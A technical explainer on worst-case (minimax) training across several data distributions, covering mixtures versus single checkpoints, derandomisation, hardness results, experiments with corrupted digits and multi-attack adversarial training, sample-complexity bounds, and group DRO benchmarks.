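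However, the linear programme minimises the mixture's loss rather than the ensemble's, so the ensemble of all fifty networks may still beat the ensemble of four. A trainer who has stored the predictions can minimise the ensemble's worst-case loss directly. This problem is convex in the probabilities, though its solution may use more than m models. Both methods should use losses from data that the networks haven't trained on, because otherwise a network with nearly zero loss on its training images would look like a perfect choice.

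### Taking one checkpoint

The simplest option is to deploy the checkpoint with the lowest worst-case loss. No checkpoint can beat the best mixture, and solving the linear programme gives the difference between them. In the table, C has a worst-case loss of 0.3 and the best mixture has 0.26. Many people would accept that difference to avoid deploying a second network.

Without measuring the losses, we can guarantee only a weak bound on the best checkpoint's worst-case loss. Suppose the losses are non-negative and the mixture's expected loss is at most M on each of the m datasets. The expected sum of a drawn model's m losses is then at most mM, so at least one checkpoint's losses sum to at most mM. Its worst-case loss is therefore also at most mM. The example of Larsen and colleagues attains this bound, with M = 1/m and a worst-case error rate of 1 for every model.

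The drop in worst-case performance from using a single solution instead of a mixture varies a lot in practice. Chen and colleagues also applied their algorithm to choosing a small group of people in a network who would spread a message to as many others as possible, when the connections were uncertain. On two versions of a graph of votes between Wikipedia users, the best single group's worst-case audience was 99.5% and 85.5% as large as the mixture's. On a small artificial network, it was only 51% as large.

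### How hard is it to find a good single model?

The checkpoints might all be poor even if a good single model exists. Chen and colleagues prove that finding such a model is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect training oracle, which is widely believed to rule out a fast algorithm that works in every case.

Their proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to find q sets in a collection that do not overlap. Each of the m elements that the sets can contain becomes a loss, and choosing a set adds 2/m to the losses of its elements and a much smaller amount to the others. If q disjoint sets exist, choosing them keeps every loss below 3/m. If they don't, any q sets overlap somewhere, and at least one loss is 4/m or more. A method that always found a solution within 1/m of the optimum could therefore tell whether the disjoint sets exist. (The theorem states a larger gap, q/m, but the proof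 only supports 1/m.)

Chen and colleagues then add m decoy solutions. Decoy i has a loss of 1 on element i and 0 on all the others. For any weights, the decoy for the element with the lowest weight minimises the weighted sum, so an oracle that always returns that decoy is perfect and easy to write. An even mixture of the decoys has an expected loss of 1/m on every element, and no mixture has a lower worst-case expected loss. The best mixture is therefore trivial to find, even though finding the best single solution is NP-hard.

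This result concerns choices among finite sets of items, and it requires the answer to be one of the original solutions, which rules out ensembles. Larsen and colleagues prove a hardness result that holds even when the answer can be any deterministic classifier, including a vote. With two labels, they look for a classifier whose worst-case error rate is within ε of the best in a given class. Assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently, either training or prediction must take more than polynomial time. This holds even if minimising the average error is easy and the trainer knows the distributions exactly.

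Their proof takes many overlapping groups of inputs and makes two datasets from each, one with every input labelled positive and one with every input labelled negative. Choosing each label by a coin flip gives an expected error rate of 1/2 on every dataset. A deterministic classifier can match this only by labelling exactly half of every group positive, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-hard.

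Both theorems concern the worst possible problems as the number of losses grows, and the second also requires the class of models to become richer and ε to shrink, so neither shows that training on four kinds of corrupted digits is hard. Corrupted copies of the same images also usually don't have contradictory labels. One exception is a corruption that turns images upside down, since the same picture can then be a 9 in one dataset and a 6 in another.

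Larsen and colleagues show how to make a mixture deterministic efficiently when the probability of each label given the input is the same in every dataset. Their method draws extra examples from every dataset to find inputs that occur often and have a clear majority label. The classifier always returns the majority label for those inputs. For every other input, it makes one random choice using the mixture's probabilities and repeats that choice whenever the input appears again. None of these other inputs has much effect on the error rate, so the random choices average out on all the datasets at once. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is finite, which is true for digital images. The resulting classifier gives repeatable answers but still has to store every network in the mixture.

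*Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) still describes the optimal strategies as inherently randomised. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026), which studies overlapping groups, lists a related question about deterministic predictors as open.

### Making a mixture repeatable

A classifier can choose a model using a hash of the input, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input, so it doesn't have to store its random choices. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019) prove in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* that, for two labels, this closely reproduces the mixture's error rates and similar averages if no single input is too common. For example, if one image makes up 20% of a dataset and half the models misread it, the image adds 10 percentage points to the mixture's error rate,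 but it adds either 0 or 20 under a repeatable rule, which always picks the same model for that image.

Hashing suits error rates, for which the ensemble has no full guarantee, and it runs only one network per prediction. Its weakness is that tiny changes to the input can change the answer. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta give the example of a randomised spam filter that stops 99% of spam, where a spammer can send hundreds of copies of one message and expect some to get through. With hashing, identical copies all get the same answer, but the spammer can add a space to each copy and try again.

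Similar people may also get different decisions. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, compare hashing with choosing one random threshold for everybody. Suppose 50% of the models in a mixture would approve one applicant and 52% would approve another. Hashing treats the two differently about half the time. With a shared threshold, they get different decisions only if it falls between 50% and 52%, a 2% chance. But if every applicant is approved by about half the models, a shared threshold approves nearly everybody or nearly nobody, so the overall approval rate is far from the mixture's. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that usually gives similar inputs the same threshold and dissimilar inputs different ones, but someone has to define which inputs count as similar.

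### Choosing what to deploy

With four corruptions and fifty saved networks, the costs are:

| Option | Networks stored | Networks run per prediction | Same input, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 50 | 1 | No |
| Mixture from the linear programme | At most 4 | 1 | No |
| The same mixture with hashing | At most 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Ensemble from the linear programme | At most 4 | At most 4 | Yes |
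| One checkpoint | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A single checkpoint takes the fewest resources to run and is the easiest to test, so it is a sensible first choice if its measured worst-case loss is close to that of the best mixture. Otherwise, the small ensemble is usually the best replacement if there is enough computing time. Hashing makes more sense when running four networks would be too slow but there is enough space to store them. Storage hardly matters if the "models" are different system prompts (standing instructions) for one language model.

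A truly random mixture is harder to debug, because a reported mistake may disappear when an engineer runs the same image again. Recording which network made each prediction solves this, but it doesn't stop users from resubmitting an image until they get the answer they want.

Whether a random draw is acceptable also depends on the decision. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta note that people often accept a lottery if they consider the procedure fair, whatever its outcome. That argument is reasonable for allocating a limited number of places among equally qualified applicants, but much less convincing for a medical diagnosis, where two patients with identical scans could get different results because the system drew different networks. Hashing would give those two patients the same result, but a third patient with an almost identical scan could still get a different one.

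## Results on corrupted digits and on several kinds of attack

In published experiments, the benefit of worst-case training over ordinary training ranges from large to almost nothing. The earliest experiments used handwritten digits with simple corruptions. Later experiments replaced these fixed corruptions with attacks, which are changes computed to make a particular model fail.

### Four sets of corrupted digits

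In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They set up four separate minimax problems, each with four losses. One loss was always on the unchanged images, and the other three came from these corruptions:

| Set | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Background | Light grey tint; gradient; checkerboard |
| Shrink | 25% shrinkage in width; in height; in both |
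| Pixel | Random noise that lowers each pixel value by 0.05 to 0.15; shifts it by up to 0.05 either way; raises it by 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Mixed | Checkerboard; 25% shrinkage in both directions; the noise that lowers pixel values |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The classifier had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, or about 0.8 million parameters. Each method produced T = 50 networks, and Chen and colleagues ran every method ten times. They compared the Hybrid Method (one randomly chosen corruption per image) and the Composite Method (all four versions of every image) with three baselines:

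- training all the networks on the same single corruption
- rotating through the corruptions, so that each network trains on only one of them
- running the Hybrid Method with all four weights fixed at 1/4, which amounts to ordinary training on the pooled data

The score is the worst-case expected loss of the mixture. In a caption of the conference version, Chen and colleagues define it with a minimum over the four losses instead of a maximum, which is almost certainly a slip. A minimum contradicts their definition of worst-case loss elsewhere in the paper, and it doesn't fit the results. A network trained on one corruption should have a low loss on that corruption, so its minimum should be low too, but even the best of these networks scored 8.85 on the Background set.

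| Training method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Rotation | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Fixed equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Worst-case training, Hybrid Method | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Worst-case training, Composite Method | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Compared with a baseline that used the Hybrid Method with fixed equal weights, worst-case training with the Composite Method lowered the worst-case loss from 2.06 to 1.31 on backgrounds, but only from 1.30 to 1.25 on pixel noise. These drops combine the effects of changing the weights and changing the method. Changing only the weights, by using worst-case training with the Hybrid Method, lowered the loss by 33% on backgrounds, 15% on shrinkage, 7% on the Mixed set and 1% on pixel noise. For pixel noise, the 95% confidence intervals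 touch, and most of the small improvement came from switching to the Composite Method.

The Pixel result makes sense because the four datasets hardly conflict. Networks trained on one kind of noise already had a worst-case loss of 1.82, so there was little to balance by adjusting the weights. However, poor transfer between corruptions doesn't guarantee a large benefit from worst-case training, because a network can do very badly on a corruption it hasn't been trained on but handle it easily after training on it. On the Mixed set, single-corruption networks did about as badly as on the Background set, yet adjusting the weights helped much less.

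Rotation did worst on all four sets. On any dataset, about three-quarters of the networks in the rotation have trained on something else. The toy case had the same problem, and an even mixture of fully specialised models had a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.35.

Several of these losses are much higher than the 2.3 that uniform guessing would give. A mean loss of 28.35 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for the correct digit, so the networks must have been extremely confident in many wrong answers. A few such mistakes can dominate the mean. If each mistake had a loss of 28.35 and every other image had a loss of zero, correcting mistakes on 2.4% of the images would account for the drop from 2.06 to 1.38 on backgrounds.

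Overconfidence also helps explain why the ensembles did so well. Averaging the predictions of the 50 networks from the Composite Method gave worst-case losses of 0.34 on backgrounds, 0.28 on shrinkage, 0.19 on pixel noise and 0.33 on the Mixed set. If one of the 50 networks gives the correct digit a probability near 1, the ensemble gives it at least about 1/50, which limits the loss to about ln 50, or 3.9. But averaging would help any collection of overconfident networks. Chen and colleagues don't report the loss of an ensemble trained with equal weights, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on worst-case training.

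Chen and colleagues also tried a larger step size, 0.56 instead of 0.118 for T = 50. The weights settled sooner and the worst-case loss was lower. The weights settled at about the same values in every run, which suggests that they reflect the corruptions more than chance in training. Only two step sizes were tested, so 0.56 may not be the best choice either.

### Longer training and no trade-off

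Chen and colleagues report only the largest loss, which leaves open what happened to the average. Cotter and colleagues give error rates for all four datasets in their 2018 experiment with the slack-variable form, though they don't specify which of the four corruption sets they used. They trained a network of the same size for 50,000 steps, with 100 images per step, and saved 100 checkpoints along the way. Their baseline was the same network trained on the pooled data. The error rates on test images were:

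| Classifier | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, mixture of all checkpoints | 2.58% | 2.66% | 2.01% | 2.52% | 2.44% |
| Pooled training, last checkpoint | 1.77% | 1.92% | 1.77% | 1.75% | 1.80% |
| Worst-case training, mixture of all checkpoints | 2.04% | 2.15% | 1.96% | 2.04% | 2.05% |
| Worst-case training, selected checkpoint | 1.66% | 1.67% | 1.63% | 1.62% | 1.65% |

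Worst-case training lowered both the highest error, from 1.92% to 1.67%, and the average error. This is consistent with the earlier point that a minimax model can never have a lower average loss than the model that minimises the average, because that point applies to exact minimisers of the training loss, and these are error rates on new images.

There was no trade-off because one network could fit all four datasets almost perfectly. The selected checkpoint misclassified at most 0.01% of the training images on any dataset, so improving the fit on one didn't require worsening it on another. In the toy case, this would mean that all three curves had their minimum at the same θ, so the average and minimax problems would have the same solution.

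The methods can still reach that solution at different speeds. At its last checkpoint, pooled training had an error of 0.40% on the second dataset's training images, five times as high as on any other dataset. Worst-case training puts more weight on whichever dataset has the highest loss, so it may have finished fitting this one sooner.

Training length probably also explains why the weights mattered more in some of the 2017 experiments. Each oracle call in those experiments used 50,000 clean images, compared with 5 million in the later run, counting repeats. When training stops early, the losses are still substantial, so the weights can affect how they are distributed among the datasets.

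The 0.25-point improvement calls for caution because the 1.67% comes from the best of 100 checkpoints, chosen by a linear programme using training data, whereas the 1.92% comes from the last checkpoint. Selecting the best pooled checkpoint would have made the comparison fairer. The two mixtures treat their checkpoints equally, and there the highest error fell from 2.66% to 2.15%. But the mixtures include poorly trained early networks, so this comparison partly reflects the speed of training.

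The improvement is also small in absolute terms. On 10,000 test images, 0.25 percentage points is 25 images, and the standard error of an error rate near 1.8% is about 13 images. All four test sets contain versions of the same digits, so the consistent improvement across them is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets were independent.

### When an attacker chooses the corruption

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes a particular model misclassify it. Attack types differ in the changes they allow. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, while an ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Other attacks warp the image slightly or shift its colours. Adversarial training defends a model by attacking it during training and teaching it to classify the altered images correctly. These images change whenever the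 model changes, unlike images with fixed corruptions.

To defend against m attack types, the trainer can minimise either their average or their maximum. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trace both objectives to work by Tramèr and Boneh in 2019. If an image has losses ℓ_1 to ℓ_m under the m attacks, the two objectives are:

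- average: the mean over images of (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_m)/m
- maximum: the mean over images of max over i of ℓ_i

This maximum is taken separately for each image, unlike the one in the minimax problem. The corresponding measure of success is union accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack on the list. If a model has 80% accuracy under each of two attacks, its union accuracy is 80% when both attacks succeed on the same images and 60% when they succeed on entirely different ones. Union accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under the most effective single attack.

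Early differences between the two objectives were small. In 2019, Wang and colleagues independently proposed the maximum for each image, combined with their penalty on uneven weights. (Maini and colleagues followed in 2020 with another method for training on several attacks at once.) For a small fully connected network on MNIST, the accuracies in the 2019 experiment were:

| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Union |
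|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.30% | 2.70% | 13.86% | 0.85% |
| ℓ∞ attack only | 98.08% | 77.70% | 69.17% | 66.34% |
| ℓ2 attack only | 98.72% | 70.03% | 81.74% | 69.14% |
| Average of both | 98.62% | 75.09% | 79.00% | 72.23% |
| Maximum of both | 98.59% | 75.96% | 79.15% | 73.43% |

Adding a second attack to the training raised union accuracy by at least 3 points, while switching from the average loss to the maximum loss added only 1.2. For a convolutional network, the switch added 0.5 points. Wang and colleagues also tested a regulariser (an extra term in the training objective) that encourages the two attacks to change the image in different directions. Training on the average loss with this regulariser gave a union accuracy of 74.14%, higher than training on the maximum loss without it.

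They also found that neither objective always did best, especially when one attack was much stronger than the other. They attribute this to heavy overlap between the changes the two attacks allow. If the stronger attack allows nearly every change the weaker one does, defending against the stronger one also protects against the weaker one.

### Bigger gains and a cost on clean images

Dai and colleagues found larger differences on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a much larger network from scratch, either on ℓ2 and warping attacks or on those two plus ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks. To reduce computation, they also tried picking one attack at random for each batch.

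| Attacks | Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Union accuracy | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Average | 87.74% | 56.55% | 47.55% | 23.7 |
| Two | Maximum | 86.18% | 57.93% | 51.72% | 23.7 |
| Two | Random | 84.91% | 58.76% | 52.15% | 10.9 |
| Four | Average | 87.77% | 54.50% | 30.39% | 51.6 |
| Four | Maximum | 84.30% | 54.18% | 37.44% | 61.1 |
| Four | Random | 86.32% | 54.27% | 30.76% | 13.2 |

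With four attacks, using the maximum raised union accuracy by about 7 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 3.5. With two attacks, it raised union accuracy by about 4 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.6. For a different pair of attacks, ℓ∞ and warping, union accuracy depended heavily on the method of training from scratch, ranging from 28.0% to 40.8%.

Minimising the maximum loss instead of the average brought the accuracies under the ℓ2 and warping attacks closer together, which is the aim of the minimax problem. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 62.2% to 58.7%, while accuracy under warping rose from 50.9% to 57.2%. Unlike the digit network, this network could not fit everything at once, and more protection against one attack meant less against the other.

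How often attacks occur determines whether the lower accuracy on clean images is acceptable. Suppose a share q of the inputs comes from an attacker who uses the most effective of the four attacks on each image. The overall accuracy, in percent, is then 87.77(1 − q) + 30.39q for average training and 84.30(1 − q) + 37.44q for maximum training. Maximum training is more accurate only if q exceeds about 33%. With two attacks, the threshold is about 27%. A lower threshold makes sense if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

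Adding clean images to the list of attacks would not protect clean accuracy. An attack can always leave the image unchanged, so its worst-case loss is at least as high as the clean loss, and including the clean loss never raises the maximum. Someone who needs a certain clean accuracy has to add a separate requirement, such as a limit on the clean loss.

Some of the loss in accuracy on clean images may be avoidable. Dai and colleagues also trained a network on the ℓ2 attack first and then added the other attacks one at a time, using a regulariser that limits how much an attack can change the network's outputs. This network reached 34.9% union accuracy and 87.6% clean accuracy, which is almost two-thirds of the benefit of training on the maximum loss, with hardly any loss of accuracy on clean images. On two other image datasets, however, training from scratch did better than this method. In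 *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) propose a regulariser that instead penalises correlations among the network's parameters. They derive it from a bound on the error on new images under attack and present it as an addition to existing adversarial training.

### Training on one attack at a time

Both objectives become expensive as the list grows, because every step has to generate every attack. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, worked with 21 attack types, including adversarial versions of snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression. They fine-tuned networks that already had some resistance to attacks and compared the average over all 21 types with picking one type at random for each step. The average took about 20 times as long and was no more accurate:

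| Dataset | One random attack per step | Average over all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 55.9% | 56.3% |

These figures are weighted averages of the accuracy under each attack, and the differences are within the variation between runs. The paper's main comparison includes neither training on the maximum nor union accuracy. An average can easily hide a failure under one attack. If accuracy under one of 21 equally weighted attacks fell from 50% to zero, the average would drop by only 2.4 points.

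In Dai and colleagues' experiments with four attacks, random selection and average training had almost the same average accuracy as training on the maximum loss, but their union accuracies were about 7 points lower. Both methods give the hardest attack the same weight as the others.

One remedy is to choose harder attacks more often. Croce and Hein proposed a fine-tuning method in 2022 that picks each attack with a probability proportional to its recent loss. Dai and colleagues used it to adapt a network to four attacks in sequence. Union accuracy reached 29.4%, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning on the maximum, but the final update took 2.3 hours instead of 8.5. Proportional probabilities are probably too even. They would give the ℓ∞ attack, by far the hardest, only about 35% of the batches if they were based on the network's final error rates. Multiplicative weights would keep increasing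 that share while the ℓ∞ loss stayed the highest.

The 2026 experiments also measured how training on one attack affects accuracy under the others. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks (ℓ1 limits the sum of the changes) improved accuracy under most weather-like and digital distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. When the networks trained on one attack after another, the losses in accuracy outweighed the gains overall.

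### Natural corruptions and larger models

Accuracy under attack can badly underestimate accuracy under an ordinary corruption. Suppose that for every image, 1% of the permitted warps fool the model. An attacker who can find them reduces accuracy to zero, but the model is right 99% of the time when the warp is chosen at random. So a low loss under a strong attack is good evidence that the model handles random changes within the same limits, but a high loss is weak evidence that it handles them badly. Real fog may also fall outside the limits of an artificial fog attack, and then the loss under that attack is little evidence of how the model handles real fog.

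Natural corruptions aren't chosen to do the most damage to each image. If some cameras produce noise and others produce blur, the relevant figures are the model's accuracies on noisy and on blurred images, not its union accuracy. The digit experiments are closer to this situation, but they used exactly the same corruptions in training and testing, and the corruption from a real camera is unlikely to match an artificial one that closely.

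A network can be much less accurate under attacks that were not included in its training. After adversarial training on the ℓ2 attack alone, the CIFAR-10 network of Dai and colleagues had an accuracy of 69.7% under that attack but only 2.1% under warping. Training on the maximum loss can also give lower accuracy under unlisted attacks than training on the average loss. Of the networks trained on ℓ2 and warping, the one that used the maximum had an accuracy of 11.2% under the unlisted ℓ∞ attack, compared with 17.2% for the one that used the average. Under recolouring, the figures were 43.1% and 45.5%.

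Results for larger models are harder to predict. More parameters make it easier to fit every dataset at once, which would shrink the trade-off, as it did for the digits. Dai and colleagues suggest that defending against more attacks may also require a larger network. But none of these comparisons changes the size of the network while keeping everything else fixed, and results from a network with 0.8 million parameters are weak evidence about one with billions. A practitioner can get some indication by first training the large model on pooled data and checking the training loss on each dataset. If these losses are all close to zero, changing the weights can do little to improve the fit to the training data, and any remaining differences between the corruptions come from how well the model handles new examples.

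## Checking that the worst case holds on new data

A model with a low worst-case loss in training can still do badly on new data, for two reasons. One of the distributions may have too few examples for its measured loss to be a good estimate of its expected loss. The network may also be large enough to fit every training example, in which case all m training losses are close to zero and minimising the largest one barely changes the model.

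### How many examples the worst case takes

Multi-distribution learning is the study of how many examples are needed to find a model with a low worst-case error over m distributions. Most of its results are for problems with two labels and depend on the VC dimension d of the class of models, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in a plane have d = 3. As before, V is the lowest worst-case error of any single model. Suppose we can tolerate a worst-case error of V + ε.

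The simple approach is to collect enough examples to learn each distribution separately. This takes about d/ε² examples per distribution, or md/ε² in total. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that about (d + m)/ε² are enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same rate independently. Ignoring constants, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05 give:

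| Number of distributions | Learned separately, md/ε² | Learned together, (d + m)/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,600,000 | 401,600 |
| 100 | 40,000,000 | 440,000 |

The saving comes from choosing where to sample. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) give an example in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* for the case where some model makes no errors. With d = 1,000 and 100 distributions, one distribution takes about 1,000 examples to learn, ten take 100 each and the other 89 take 10 each, but nobody knows which is which. If the sample sizes must be fixed in advance, every distribution needs 1,000 examples, or 100,000 in all. If data can be collected in three rounds, the first round takes 10 examples from each distribution, which is enough to learn the 89 easy ones and identify them. The second takes 100 from each of the remaining 11, and the third takes 1,000 from the hardest, for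 a total of 3,100.

The rate of (d + m)/ε² assumes that the learner can choose during training which distribution to sample next. For datasets of fixed size, the best known bound is md/ε². Haghtalab and colleagues show that roughly √m rounds of data collection are enough to achieve the (d + m)/ε² rate.

The better rate also applies to a mixture of models. Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that must return a single model from the class can need md/ε² examples. Deploying one checkpoint can therefore require more data and lose the guarantee on the loss.

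When the corruption is deliberate, one labelled clean image provides an example of every corruption. About d/ε² clean images, or 400,000 here, are therefore enough to estimate all four losses, plus a small extra term that grows like ln m. The trainer still processes 1.6 million corrupted images, which takes extra computing time but no extra labelling. The difference between the two formulas matters much more when the datasets come from separate sources.

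Accurate models also require less data. *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) improves the bound to about (d + m)(V + ε)/ε². With four distributions, this is about 40,000 examples if V = 0.05 and 20,000 if V = 0.

### What label noise adds

Labels are rarely perfect, and Hanashiro and colleagues studied what happens when a bounded share of them is wrong. They assume that one classifier is the best on every distribution and that each label disagrees with it with a probability below some fixed level under 1/2. With a single distribution, about d/ε examples are enough, as they would be without noise. One might therefore hope for (d + m)/ε with m distributions. They prove that the cost is instead about

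d/ε + m · min(1/ε², d/ε).

For d = 1,000, m = 4 and ε = 0.05, this is 20,000 + 1,600 = 21,600 examples, so the extra term adds only 8%. At ε = 0.001, the extra term alone is 4 million examples, as many as learning the four distributions separately would need.

The extra term is the number of labels needed to check that a classifier is near-optimal on each distribution. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best possible classifier has a measured error of about 25%, and the learner has to tell it apart from one with 30%. With 400 labels, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the difference is just large enough to detect. Detecting such small differences requires the 1/ε² labels in the formula. Alternatively, the learner can use d/ε labels to learn a good reference classifier for that distribution, then compare the two classifiers on the same examples. Most wrong labels then count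 against both classifiers and cancel, so the comparison takes only about 1/ε more labels.

Data from the other distributions can't replace this check. In the proof, one unidentified distribution contains a hard testing problem, so the learner has to test them all. Checking the excess error, which is how far the classifier's error is above the unknown lowest error on each distribution, adds a term of m√d/ε to the lower bound, or about 2,500 examples here.

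Hanashiro and colleagues let the learner choose where to sample and return a different classifier for each distribution. A learner with fixed datasets and one model has fewer options, so the lower bounds apply to it too.

If the trainer can't get more data, they can make each loss deliberately pessimistic. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, replace each group's loss with its worst value over a ball of distributions around that group's data. In practice, they use gradient ascent to change each training example so that its loss, minus a penalty for the size of the change, increases. This also covers small shifts within a group, but the trainer has to choose the penalty.

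None of these formulas gives a useful sample size for a neural network. The digit network of Chen and colleagues had about 0.8 million parameters. If d were that large, (d + m)/ε² would be 320 million images, yet Cotter and colleagues got test errors below 2% with a network of the same size and a standard digit dataset. The bounds are more useful for comparing ways of collecting data.

### When the network fits every group

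In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a misleading clue predicts the label for most training examples. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a clue to contradiction. Each combination of label and clue formed a group. The smallest group had 56 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds, 1,387 of 162,770 images in CelebA and 1,521 of 206,175 sentence pairs in MultiNLI.

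They fine-tuned pretrained networks that are small by current standards, and varied the regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One kind was a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and another was to stop training early. The accuracies on the worst group of test examples were:

| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
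|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, and group DRO barely changed the worst group's test accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say it also made little difference on Waterbirds, but the worst group's test accuracy there rose by 17 points.

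The strong penalty was 10,000 times the standard one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. The networks could no longer fit every training example, so the training objective determined which ones they got wrong. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group's *training* examples was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. With either kind of extra regularisation, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by at most 2.8 points. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, and only early stopping worked.

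The rows with extra regularisation overstate the benefit of group DRO, because most of these settings made ordinary training much worse on the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, group DRO still improved worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI.

Small groups also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest group (56 images) and 0.03 for the largest (3,498 images). Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When the datasets are corrupted copies of the same images, n is the same for all of them, so the adjustment has no effect.

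There is now a theoretical explanation for the results with standard settings. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why earlier benchmarks had usually found no advantage for reweighting over ordinary training ("ERM"). Suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples: the input (1, 0, 0) with answer 1 and the input (0, 1, 0) with answer 2. Gradient descent on the squared error never moves the third parameter and converges to (1, 2, 0). Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second parameter converge faster, but the final model is the same.

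In general, each step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the answers, so training reaches it whatever the weights are. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to weights that change during training, including those of group DRO, provided the weights settle at positive values. They also extend it to very wide networks trained for a very long time. Regularisation changes the conclusion only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data, which agrees with the earlier experiments.

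Training fewer parameters may be another way to keep a network from fitting all its training data. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, used the group DRO objective to train only 8,320 parameters of a pretrained model for tabular data, 0.016% of the total. The model makes predictions using attention over labelled examples, and the new parameters change which examples get the attention. In a simulation where two groups each made up 45% of the data and two each made up 5%, training raised the median share of attention from rare-group examples to their own group from 23% to 56%. On five real benchmarks, average worst-group accuracy was substantially higher than for the unadapted model, even though Kim and colleagues found the groups by clustering instead of using true group labels.

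### Is the maximum better than balanced data?

Group DRO gives rare groups more weight than ordinary training does, so its advantage might come from balancing the groups rather than from minimising the maximum. Sagawa and colleagues checked this by also training on batches that drew every group equally often. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison and added an even simpler method, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They also included CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not. The worst-group accuracies were:

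| Dataset | Experiment | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Balanced subset | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sagawa | 63.7% | 88.0% | Not tested | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | Idrissi | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | Sagawa | 47.8% | 83.3% | Not tested | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Idrissi | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | Sagawa | 66.4% | 64.8% | Not tested | 77.7% |
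| MultiNLI | Idrissi | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | Idrissi | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

In the later experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, ordinary training did far better, which removed most of group DRO's lead over ordinary training. Group DRO's lead over training with balanced batches was uncertain even in the original experiments. On CelebA, that lead was 5.6 points, about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

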